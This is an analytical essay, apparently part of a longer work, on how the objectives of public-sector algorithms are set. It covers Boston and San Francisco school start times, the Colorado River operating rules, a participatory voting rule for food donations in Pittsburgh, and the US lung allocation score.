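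Two of the four goals made this worse because they only counted students on one side of a cutoff time. An elementary school that finishes at 1:30 satisfies "not after 4:00" as well as one that finishes at 3:30. Some schools did get a 1:30 finish, which Ito describes as particularly exasperating for parents. A constraint on the earliest finishing time would have prevented this. The team caught the fault in its transport proxy by counting buses on a computer, but it had no similar test for the district's goals, so their faults came out in public.

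The survey also drew fewer replies at schools with more disadvantaged students. To steady the scores of schools with few replies, the team added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the average preferences of all parents who replied. At a school where only three real parents replied, half of the parents' score came from the citywide average. The uneven response probably had little effect on the final plan, because the district had stopped optimising the satisfaction score. But it left the district unsure whether working hours led poorer households to want different times for their younger children.

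That gap helps explain why two civil rights groups opposed a plan meant to help the families they represent. The Regulatory Review reports that the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice came out against it, arguing that lower-income households have less flexibility and would struggle to adjust. The plan gave racial groups equal shares of good start times, but that is only a proxy for an equal burden. A parent who works fixed shifts may find an hour's change much harder than one who can work from home.

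Some families would have objected whatever the district did. The MIT researchers noticed that most critics came from wealthier neighbourhoods, and Ito doubts that privileged families would have given up good times voluntarily. Families who gained had less reason to turn up. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas said afterwards, according to K-12 Dive. This explanation clearly has some merit, but it does not account for the civil rights groups' objections, and a photograph of a protest is weak evidence about the motives of everyone who signed a petition.

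It also does not explain the size of the revolt. Any new schedule will have losers, but the objective determines how many there are and how much each loses. A plan that moved a third of schools by half an hour would still have met opposition, but less of it. Most plausibly, Boston's objective put too little value on stability, and a year of consultation about general goals gave nobody a reason to notice. Goodman warns that more stability would have meant less equity, since the existing times favoured better-off families. The district never presented the decision to the public as a conflict between those two values.

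### Boston since 2017

The district could cancel the plan in two weeks because it had not yet taken effect, but correcting the objective was slower. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the withdrawal as a delay to allow more time to adjust the weights and constraints, and they reported in 2019 that the times were still under review. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin (*Management Science*, January 2026), calls San Francisco's 2021 change to its start times the first in the United States to be driven by optimisation. If this is right, Boston had not put a revised plan into effect more than three and a half years after the protests.

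The Boston district kept using optimisers for less contentious decisions. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district ran the routing algorithm for a second year. *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, by Bertsimas and Delarue, describes how the district used a simplified tool in the summer of 2021 to compare the cost of several summer school plans and to assign students to sites.

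### How San Francisco chose its times

In December 2020 the chief of operations for San Francisco's public schools asked Delarue for help. A 2019 California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and the district had until autumn 2022 to comply. Its schools had as many as 18 different start times.

Delarue told UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, that the team aimed this time to find schedules that were "good enough" instead of the best one. The team used a simpler approximation of transport costs than in Boston, so the computer could produce a schedule in tens of seconds. According to Lian's earlier abstract of the paper, the other two parts of the method were a large and varied set of near-optimal schedules and an interface for exploring them. The set contained a few thousand schedules, none of which would push bus spending far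 over budget. The interface was a Google spreadsheet in which officials ticked boxes for the conditions they wanted and saw which schedules met them.

This approach, interactive optimisation, lets people work out their objective by looking at plans. The paper models the usual arrangement as two teams that keep waiting for each other. Officials cannot say what they want until they see what is possible, but researchers need to know what to optimise before they can show them. In the model, reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster.

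The district had its new times by April 2021, four months after the first call, and they took effect that August. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many nearby elementary schools would finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. The district saves nearly $5.5 million a year on transport.

*New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (INFORMS, 2025) reports that the tool also showed San Francisco's officials how each choice affected existing routines, costs and community preferences. Boston's formula had missed the effect on existing routines.

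It is less clear that families had much influence on the choice. The paper's abstract and Darden's article describe policymakers exploring the schedules. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says that parents and principals explored them too, and concludes that optimisation should be in the hands of the people it affects. If mostly officials explored the schedules, San Francisco is better evidence that officials benefit from looking at many plans before committing to one.

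The district surveyed parents and staff in 2022, and INFORMS reports that a majority of those at elementary schools approved of the changes. The paper's abstract puts the survey's size at about 27,000 people. *Surprise?* (2023), a poster from Georgia Tech, counts 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank. The 27,000 may be the number of people who received the survey, in which case under a quarter replied.

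The poster gives average satisfaction as 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. Asian respondents averaged 3.41, white respondents 3.24 and African American respondents 2.98. Respondents were judging start times they had lived with for a year, which Boston's parents never had the chance to do.

### How much the state law explains

Unlike Boston, San Francisco was legally required to start its high schools later. Local officials therefore did not have to decide the most basic question, whether teenagers should start later at all, and they could cite the requirement to anyone who wanted to keep the old times. The requirement also narrowed their options, because only elementary schools could legally start at 7:50, one of the three new times.

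The law did not specify which elementary schools should start at 7:50, though, or require the district to save money or finish a year early. The optimiser and the spreadsheet probably account for most of the savings and for how quickly the district set the start times.

They deserve less credit for the public's acceptance. San Francisco's schools were teaching online in 2020–21, and Delarue calls the planned reopening a chance to start with "a clean slate". Families who had spent a year at home had no morning routine for new start times to disrupt, so the goal that Boston left out mattered less in San Francisco. Together, the law and the closures could explain the difference in reception even if the tool contributed nothing. A better test would compare San Francisco with other California districts that reopened under the same law without such a tool.

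The district's experience with school assignment also suggests that good tools are not enough. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe their work on new zones for deciding which schools children can attend. San Francisco approved the zone policy in 2020 for use from the 2026–27 school year, so even the original timetable left six years between approval and first use.

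### Conversations in place of spreadsheets

Drossman and colleagues asked whether an AI model could do the researchers' part of this work. They reduced the San Francisco problem to 10 schools and three start times, which still leaves 59,049 possible schedules. One language model played a principal, a parent or another stakeholder, with a hidden formula for how much that person valued each schedule. A second model asked questions, ran an optimiser and proposed schedules.

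Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated stakeholders got their best possible schedule 65% of the time. They got it only 17% of the time with a single exchange, even when they tried to say everything relevant at the start. Agents with tools built for the problem did better than general chatbots, though the gap narrowed with newer models.

Even a simulated person with fixed preferences could rarely state them well enough in advance, which fits what happened in both cities. Real people may also change their minds when they see a plan. An assistant of this kind could make specifying an objective much faster and cheaper for districts that cannot hire a team from MIT. But each conversation served one person with one set of preferences, so ten principals using the assistant separately could end up with ten different schedules.

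## Water from the Colorado River

San Francisco's officials could use their tool to look through thousands of schedules and pick one. In 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs dams in the American West, offered a similar tool to everyone with a stake in the Colorado River. But no user could choose for the others, and the seven states that share the river never agreed on a plan.

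### Two reservoirs and their users

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. Its two largest reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. Operating rules determine how much water Powell releases each year and how far deliveries from Mead fall when water is short. In a normal year, Arizona, California and Nevada (the Lower Basin) can use 7.5 million acre-feet from Mead. One acre-foot supplies about three households for a year. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin. Thirty tribes also have an interest in the river, though some of their rights have not yet been legally quantified. A 1944 treaty entitles Mexico to a share.

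The rules adopted in 2007 expired in 2026. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), the formal decision that replaces them, acknowledges that they were not robust enough. By August 2026 the two reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Powell began filling in 1963. If Powell drops below 3,490 feet above sea level, Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate power, and water can leave only through outlets that may not work reliably for long periods.

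Correcting the 2007 rules was slow. The Lower Basin began pilot drought measures in 2014, a larger drought plan followed in 2019, and emergency operations began in 2021. If the pilot measures count as the first public sign that the rules were too weak, the first major revision came five years later and did not stop the decline.

### Searching for operating rules

A plan for the reservoirs is a rule rather than a fixed schedule of releases. It might cut Lower Basin deliveries by half a million acre-feet when Mead falls below one level and by a million when it falls below a lower one. A computer can vary both the levels and the amounts. RiverWare's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool Training Session* (2023) lists seven approaches to releases from Powell and eight to Lower Basin deliveries, which makes 56 combinations, each with dozens of settings.

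To test a rule, Reclamation runs it through the Colorado River Simulation System, a model of the river and its reservoirs. Slides from a 2023 user meeting for the modelling software, RiverWare, confirm that the search for good rules used an evolutionary algorithm called Borg. Such an algorithm starts with random rules, simulates each one, and scores it separately on several goals, such as storage and deliveries. It keeps the rules on the trade-off curve so far, makes new ones by mixing and altering them, and repeats. This method, called many-objective search, returns a set of rules instead of a single winner, so nobody has to supply weights for the goals. Someone still has to choose the goals and specify the smallest difference on each that Borg should count.

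The scores depend on how much water the river will carry. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that scientists expect a drier river but do not agree on how likely any particular amount of drying is. Planners call this deep uncertainty. An estimate that Powell has a 10% chance of falling too low could be badly wrong if it rests on the wrong set of futures. For its environmental study, Reclamation combined 400 sequences of river flow with three sets of starting reservoir levels to produce 1,200 futures, each running from 2027 to 2060.

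Reclamation then calculated the share of futures in which each rule met a goal, such as keeping Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. It calls this share the rule's robustness. A robustness of 60% does not mean a 60% chance of success, since nobody claims that the 1,200 futures are equally likely. Even the ranking of rules can depend on which futures are in the set. If one rule works better in short, severe droughts and another in long, mild ones, adding more futures with short, severe droughts will favour the first.

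It is often more useful to know the conditions in which a rule fails than the probability that it will fail. A machine-learning algorithm takes one measure of flow at a time, such as the average over the driest ten years, and finds a cutoff that separates success from failure. The cutoff is set so that the rule succeeds in about 90% of the futures where the algorithm predicts success. One option, the Supply Driven Alternative, would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year for ten years. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021.

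The public web tool opened in November 2023 with hundreds of strategies already loaded. Users could set thresholds for whatever they cared about, see which strategies met them, and design new strategies for the tool to simulate. Reclamation had formally begun the process in June 2023, so the search took five months at most. Neither basin submitted a proposal until March 2024.

### When no plan passes

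A filter of this kind can leave nothing. Suppose the search returns the four plans below, with cuts in millions of acre-feet a year. (The figures are invented.)

| Plan | Lower Basin cut | Upper Basin cut | Futures in which Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Acceptable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 40% | Neither |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 55% | Neither |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 75% | Upper Basin |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 75% | Lower Basin |

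Both basins want Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in at least 70% of futures. The Lower Basin will not take a cut of more than 1.5 million acre-feet, and the Upper Basin will not take any cut. Under these limits, each basin accepts only one plan, which the other rejects.

The two sides in this example agree about the model and the target for Powell, and their preferred plans save the same total amount of water. A longer search would help only if it found a rule that protected Powell with smaller cuts. Otherwise one side has to change its threshold, perhaps in return for money.

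### Four years of proposals

The real negotiations went much the same way. The two basins submitted separate proposals in March 2024 and revised them the following winter. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), the agency modelled both and judged neither an adequate basis for running the two reservoirs together. KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026) reports that only the Lower Basin offered new cuts. The Upper Basin argued that it already uses less water when less snow melts, but still has to send a fixed amount downstream.

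The most promising idea came in 2025, when all seven states considered releasing a share of the river instead of a fixed quantity. In the version that Reclamation studied as the Supply Driven Alternative, Powell would release 65% of the river's average natural flow over three years. That is 7.8 million acre-feet if the flow averages 12 million, and 6.5 million if it averages 10 million. The existing criteria set a target of at least 8.23 million in either case. A percentage divides the risk of a dry river between the basins, and nobody has to predict how dry it will be. The states would still have had to agree on the percentage, and in 2026 they turned to other ideas.

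Reclamation's draft environmental study, published in January 2026, contained five options and named no favourite, to leave room for a deal. In *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*, McNeece (2026) contrasted the stalled talks with the progress of the agency's experts, who had produced 1,600 pages. The states missed several deadlines, even though the Secretary of the Interior brought all seven governors together more than once. On 1 May the three Lower Division States (2026) offered to save at least 3.2 million acre-feet by the end of 2028, through cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet in each of two years and about 700,000 acre-feet of further conservation.

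### The department decides

The final study came out on 31 July with six options. The maximum cuts in the Lower Basin, including assumed reductions for Mexico, ranged from 0.6 to 4 million acre-feet a year across the options. The Interior Department chose an option that leaves most of the numbers open. In 2023 it had expected to set rules for about 20 years, but on 21 August 2026 it adopted a ten-year framework, and it plans to write new detailed rules every two years.

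The framework allows Lower Basin cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40% of the normal supply, and releases from Powell of 5 to 12 million. Coyote Gulch's *The Colorado River water supply crisis in a few graphs* (2026) notes that the wording seems to permit even larger cuts in extraordinary circumstances. The framework's principles include responding to the river's actual flow, protecting the dams, and giving priority to plans the states agree on. These principles have no weights, so the Secretary decides how to trade them off within the limits. Other laws add constraints. For example, federal wildlife officials had to confirm that the framework would not threaten the survival of two fish, the razorback sucker and the humpback chub, although it will probably harm both.

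The first two-year rules cut Lower Basin deliveries by 1.25 million acre-feet in 2027. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) puts Arizona's cut at 760,000 acre-feet (about 27% of its normal allocation), California's at 440,000 (about 10%) and Nevada's at 50,000 (about 17%). An equal percentage cut would be 17% for each state. Arizona gives up more because in 1968 Congress ranked the Central Arizona Project, the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson, behind California's older rights.

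This division depends on an agreement that the three states have not finished. If they fail, the Secretary will divide shortages according to the "Law of the River", the collection of treaties, compacts, statutes and court decrees that governs it. The department's own list of definitions admits that nobody has a universally agreed definition of that term. (There is also a slip in the drafting. One passage says that the study's modelling assumptions "shall not" predetermine how the Secretary divides shortages, and a later passage leaves out the "not".)

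The department first asked the public for ideas in June 2022, and the new rules took effect on 1 October 2026, so setting them took four years and three months. The department met that deadline because the old rules were expiring and the dams still had to be operated. The next rules should be quicker to correct. A review begins in October of the second year, the states have until 1 May to submit agreed recommendations, and new rules are due on 1 August. But the states may have to repeat the same argument every two years.

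### Did the shared tool help?

By November 2025, 791 people had registered to use the web tool, and users had created 356 strategies. Reclamation credits the tool with a major role in designing an option in the study that grew out of a proposal by conservation groups. The tool also helped Reclamation, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service define goals for another option. One of the tool's aims, according to the Water Resources Research Center (2024), was to let everyone explore strategies "on an equal basis". A small conservation group could therefore test its ideas on the same river model as a state government.

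Using the tool probably reduced disagreement about facts, such as how a given rule would affect Lake Powell in a long drought. There is little evidence for this, because nobody seems to have measured how much the parties disagreed before and after using it. Both basins already accepted that the river carries less water than it used to, so the tool may have been most useful on the questions they disagreed about least.

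The tool was much less help in deciding who should bear the shortage. At launch, according to RiverWare's training slides, it did not model voluntary conservation or the way shortages would be divided among users. In the invented example, the column for Upper Basin cuts would be missing, and that column contains the only difference between plans 3 and 4 that matters for the Upper Basin. Reclamation had some reason to leave this out, because showing how much each user would lose would have meant assuming answers to legal questions that the states were disputing. The final study did model particular ways of dividing shortages, and the department then stated that it was not adopting them.

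The tool also had no formal place in the negotiations. The Bureau of Reclamation drew on users' strategies but did not treat them as official input, and the states held their talks in private. In *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023), Reclamation told participants in its training programme that the group was not meant to develop options together.

The dispute over legal rights is even harder for a model to resolve. According to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*, the Upper Basin states refused mandatory cuts because they believe the law gives them priority. ABC15's *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* reports that they also argue they have never used their full allocation under the 1922 compact between the states. Arizona's governor says they owe her state water. A simulation can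 estimate how much water will flow past Glen Canyon Dam under each rule, but a court may have to decide how much the Upper Basin must send.

### In court

Nevada sued the Interior Department three days after the decision. Heath (2026), in *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*, reports that the state could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet under the decision, far more than the 50,000 in the proposed sharing agreement. Nevada's main argument is procedural. Federal law requires agencies to study the harm a decision may do, and Nevada says the department did not study it properly. The case therefore involves a dispute about facts, but more about damage to cities and businesses than about the behaviour of the river.

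Arizona asked to join the lawsuit on 16 October, and the Central Arizona Project followed less than two weeks later. The federal government has asked for more time to respond. Nevada wants the court to throw out the plan, but the suit does not include a request for an immediate pause, according to a water lawyer quoted in KJZZ's *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada* (2026). The new rules therefore remain in force for now, and Arizona's cuts are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

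If Nevada wins, the department may have to redo its plan, but that would not settle how much water the Upper Basin owes. To settle that, one state would probably have to sue another in the Supreme Court, which Arizona's water director says is "not off the table". *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Central Arizona Project is still trying to finalise an agreement with California and Nevada that would last only until the end of 2028.

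## Food donations in Pittsburgh

The seven Colorado River states could not agree on a plan, so the federal government chose for them. People who disagree can also keep their own views and vote on each decision. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Voting on every donation would take people too much time, so a computer model of each person votes for them.

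When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher picks a recipient, and a volunteer signs up through an app to drive the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had used recently, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' workload and get more food to the places that needed it most. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer ones can mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance recipients' need against driving distance.

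### From answers to a model

The researchers worked with 23 participants over a year: three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). Fifteen completed every individual session. The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them.

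The researchers first chose the factors that the rule could use. They took the eight that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the number of clients a recipient serves, the income, poverty and access to food in its clients' neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and the type of food. The researchers therefore helped choose the goals.

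Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of randomly generated recipients and said which one in each pair should get a donation. A program used these answers to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. It assumed that people score each recipient with a weighted sum of the factors, plus some random error, and pick the one with the higher score.

For example, suppose someone's weights are −2 for travel time and 1.5 for poverty, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry in a wealthier area, at 0.25 for travel time and 0.2 for poverty, scores −0.2. A more distant pantry in a poor area, at 0.5 and 0.8, scores 0.2. If the random error in the difference between two scores follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.4 means the person will choose the pantry in the poorer area about 66% of the time. The program searches for the weights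 that make the person's actual answers most likely.

Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to each factor, then test it on a few pairs and adjust it. Those who changed their minds while doing this could answer another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model, and 13 of them did.

To compare the two models, the researchers asked the volunteers for answers to 50 new pairs. Across the 14 people with full results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules 78%. Guessing would get 50%. Results varied widely between people. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56% of answers, against 80% for the written rule.

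The researchers then showed participants graphs of both models, without saying which was which, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants could therefore catch a fault in their own model before it affected any donations, whereas Boston's families discovered the faults in their district's objective only when the new school times came out.

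Ten of the 15 people chose the learned model and five chose the written rule. One of the five, who worked for a recipient organisation, kept his written rule even though the learned model predicted 90% of his answers and the rule only 76%. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from a series of individual cases. His view seems reasonable, and it means predictive accuracy cannot determine which model represents a person best.

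Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. The learned models could not represent this preference because they used straight-line rating scales. The researchers tried adding curves, but with so few answers per person, this made the predictions slightly worse.

### Counting the votes

All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient organisations had three.

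For every donation, each model ranks all eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose five models have one vote each. Three rank the recipients A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Recipient | Points from three models | Points from two models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
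| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Under the Borda rule, B wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority ranks A first. A rule that counted only first places would send the food to A. The Borda rule favours a recipient that everybody ranks fairly high over one that a narrow majority likes best, so choosing this rule is itself a decision about the objective.

Now suppose C is closed that afternoon. With two recipients left, A gets 3 points and B gets 2, so the food goes to A. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, but which of them gets the donation depends on whether C is open. This breaks one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

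The researchers had a good technical reason for choosing the Borda rule, which tolerates mistakes by the imperfect models. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Ariel Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, explains informally that if two options' true scores are far enough apart, errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to swap them. The theorem treats errors as random departures from each person's true ranking, so it gives less assurance if many models are wrong in the same way, as they might be about medium-sized organisations.

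Participants liked the rule, and some called it democratic. But three had trouble thinking of an alternative, so their approval is weak evidence that they would have chosen it over other voting rules.

The dispatcher makes the final decision, not the vote. The program takes about five seconds to recommend recipients, and it shows the dispatcher the top twelve with their scores and how each group ranked them. Almost all participants wanted a person to keep making the final decision. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Ridge, writing on behalf of Food Rescue Hero, the charity's software platform, similarly argues for local knowledge in *People Over Algorithms*.

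### A test on past donations

Lee and colleagues applied the rule to 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' choices.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Inequality of donations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
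| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |

The Gini index is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32, so the rule spread donations fairly evenly while favouring poorer areas.

The rule did better than the dispatchers on both distance and equity, so the dispatchers could have improved on one without doing worse on the other. This makes the test less informative about participation, because the researchers compared the rule only with dispatchers and with chance, and not with a formula that the three staff members could have written quickly. Every group's average model ranked distance among its top three factors and favoured needier recipients, so a formula from the staff alone might have captured most of the gains.

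The simulation probably also makes the rule look slightly better than it is. It excluded recipients that were closed or could not take a certain type of food, but dispatchers faced other constraints too. For example, a dispatcher who passed over a nearby pantry may have known that its fridge was full.

### What participants learned

In interviews, all the participants said that the charity's openness and concern for fairness made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Eight felt more warmly towards the charity, partly because they had found the decisions hard themselves. But the participants were volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and one donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A charity could not easily build that kind of trust with thousands of people.

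The charity also lost some trust by being open. One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her, and concluded that their principles differed from hers. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it.

The staff learned things that would have been useful even without an algorithm. Some had been favouring medium-sized recipients and others large ones, without realising that they differed. They had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but some volunteers gave a recipient's need as much weight as travel time. One staff member suspected that she had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

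### When answers change

The reliability of a model built from a person's answers depends on the reliability of those answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants saw some of the pairs repeatedly, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people almost always gave the same answer each time. On pairs chosen to be controversial, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. In one such pair from the second study, one patient would gain 20 years of life, while the other would gain 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent.

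This limits how accurate a model can be. If someone gives their usual answer to hard questions 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right only 86% of the time. Some of the Pittsburgh models' errors may therefore come from people's inconsistency rather than from flaws in the models. The comparison is rough, because the Pittsburgh pairs were random and presumably included many easy ones.

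Random slips are a fairly minor problem, since asking more questions averages them out. But Boerstler and colleagues also found that models fitted to one person's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions. This suggests that people may change how they decide, a problem that more questions would not fix.

In Pittsburgh, one staff member wrote a rule that favoured income and poverty. When she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of real deliveries and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she judged travel time and the date of the last donation to be most important in practice. Both the rule and the model reflected her sincere views. She held about 15 of the 100 votes, so her choice between them mattered more than the views of any four recipient organisations.

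Some changes of mind are welcome, and the Pittsburgh method allows for them by alternating between cases and rules. One volunteer who had treated an organisation's size inconsistently decided, while writing a rule, that size should not matter. Boerstler and colleagues did not measure whether group decisions are also unstable. Individual changes may cancel out when many people vote, but this is less likely with three people holding 46% of the votes.

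### Who loses when people set the objective

Participation might also make a system less efficient, since people may ask for things the designer would have left out. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) studies this mathematically. In the standard approach, a designer maximises the total value that people get from their shares. In the participatory version, people also report how much they dislike having less than others and how much they dislike having more, and the designer subtracts these penalties from the total.

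Suppose ten pantries want a truckload of food that can be divided. One values the whole load at 10 and the other nine value it at 9. The standard approach gives everything to the first pantry, for a total value of 10. Now suppose each pantry mildly dislikes inequality, so we subtract 0.1 times its average shortfall relative to the others and 0.1 times its average advantage over them. The best plan then gives every pantry food it values at about 0.91, for a total of 9.1.

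The total falls by 9%, and in this example it would fall by less than 10% no matter how many pantries joined. This fits the paper's general result that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to people's dislike of inequality but does not depend on the number of people. The first pantry, however, loses 91% of what it had. The paper proves that one participant's share can shrink by a factor close to the number of participants, even when the total barely changes.

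The model does not test the Pittsburgh rule, which is based on people's judgements about who should get food rather than on a reported dislike of inequality. But it is a reason to look at individual recipients as well as averages. When dispatchers allocated the food, one organisation received 59 donations in five months. No organisation received more than 20 under the voting rule, so this organisation would have lost at least 39 carloads of food, or about 2,300 meals. The loss may well be fair, but the organisation would surely want to know about it before the rule took effect.

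A recipient might also try to shape its answers to get more food. Lee and colleagues think this is virtually impossible because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems too confident, since a large pantry could gain on almost every donation by giving more weight to size, although with three votes out of 100 it would not gain much.

### Whether the charity used the rule

The researchers built their tool into software that the charity already used, and in 2019 they said their next step was a field trial. In a lecture seven years later, Procaccia still presented only the results on past donations, so it is unclear whether the rule ever directed any real food. If it did, setting the rule took at least a year. The researchers hoped to let people update their models at any time, but there is no record of a revision.

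*Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved* describes a common problem with such projects, which is that academic labs are not set up to maintain software. The models also need upkeep. For example, the database for the 2018 test had 380 eligible recipients, but a staff member more recently spoke of 800.

412 Food Rescue has used other algorithms. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes one that picks which volunteers to notify about a delivery, and a randomised trial found that it significantly increased the share of deliveries that volunteers claimed. In *RescueLens*, Raman, Tang and colleagues describe an AI tool that has sorted volunteers' comments since May 2025 and flags donors and recipients that cause repeated problems. Neither tool decides who gets food, and hardly anyone would object to their purposes, as with Boston's bus routes.

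An algorithm does choose recipients at another charity, IHN, which finds food banks for truckloads of food that would otherwise go to landfill. Alexandros Psomas, who had worked on the Pittsburgh project, helped build the algorithm. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) explain that they selected it using theory and experiments, without a vote among stakeholders. The platform went into use in April 2024. Food banks can still refuse a load.

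## Donor lungs in the United States

Unlike the Pittsburgh voting rule, the score that ranks Americans who need a lung transplant has been in real use since March 2023, and that use has revealed faults. The organisation responsible corrected one in under seven months. In 2026 it changed the score again, this time despite the misgivings of its own experts.

That organisation is the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs. Specialist committees draft its policies and a board of directors approves them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, operated it under contract while the committee developed the score.

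When a donor's lungs become available, a computer scores and ranks the eligible candidates. The local organisation that recovers the organs offers the lungs to the candidate at the top, then works down the list until somebody accepts. In 2018 the lists for adult donors averaged 402 names, which a computer can sort in a fraction of a second.

### From 36 categories to one score

Under the old system, the computer sorted candidates into 36 categories by distance, age and blood type, and ranked them by medical need only within each category. For an adult donor's lungs, everyone listed at a hospital within 250 nautical miles (about 460 km) came before everyone further away. In the proposal for the new system, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller (2021) points out that a very urgent patient 251 miles away could not move ahead of a healthier one at 249.

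The new system, continuous distribution, replaces the categories with a composite score out of 100.

| Component | Maximum points | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | People likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | People likely to live longest over the next five years |
| Blood type | 5 | People whose blood type makes a donor hard to find |
| Antibodies | 5 | People whose immune systems would reject most donors' lungs |
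| Height | 5 | Very short and very tall people |
| Age | 20 | Anyone under 18 when they joined the list |
| Past donation | 5 | Anyone who has donated an organ while alive |
| Travel efficiency | 5 | People whose hospital is cheap to reach from the donor's |
| Proximity efficiency | 5 | People whose hospital is close, for reasons other than cost |

The rating scales matter as much as these weights. If a candidate can expect to live d days of the next year without a transplant, the urgency points are 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1)/24. Someone with no days left gets 25 points, about 6 more than someone with 30 days, but the difference between 300 and 330 days is only 0.4 points. The committee reasoned that losing a day takes away a quarter of the remaining chances of a person with four days left, but only 1% of those of a person with 100 days. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight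 line, because there the committee wanted the most years of life from each lung, regardless of who received them.

### What the old categories valued

To compare the new weights with the old policy, the committee needed to know what the old policy had prioritised, which was not obvious from its 36 categories. Revealed preference analysis infers what people value from the choices they make. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021), Stewart, Wood and colleagues applied it to the ranking program, treating each list as a set of choices. They took 6,466 lists for adult donors from 2018 and searched for the weighted sum that came closest to reproducing their order.

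In the result, each point of medical need on the old hundred-point scale adds 0.04, and each nautical mile subtracts 0.007. Having the same blood type as the donor, rather than a merely compatible one, adds 2.016. At these weights, 25 points of medical need are worth 143 nautical miles, and an identical blood type is worth 288.

The fitted score put candidates in much the same order as the real lists, with an average correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings differed most at the zone boundaries. For example, among patients with the donor's blood type, the old policy put one with a need of 50 at 200 miles ahead of one with a need of 90 at 251 miles, but the fitted score gives the first 1.6 and the second 2.9.

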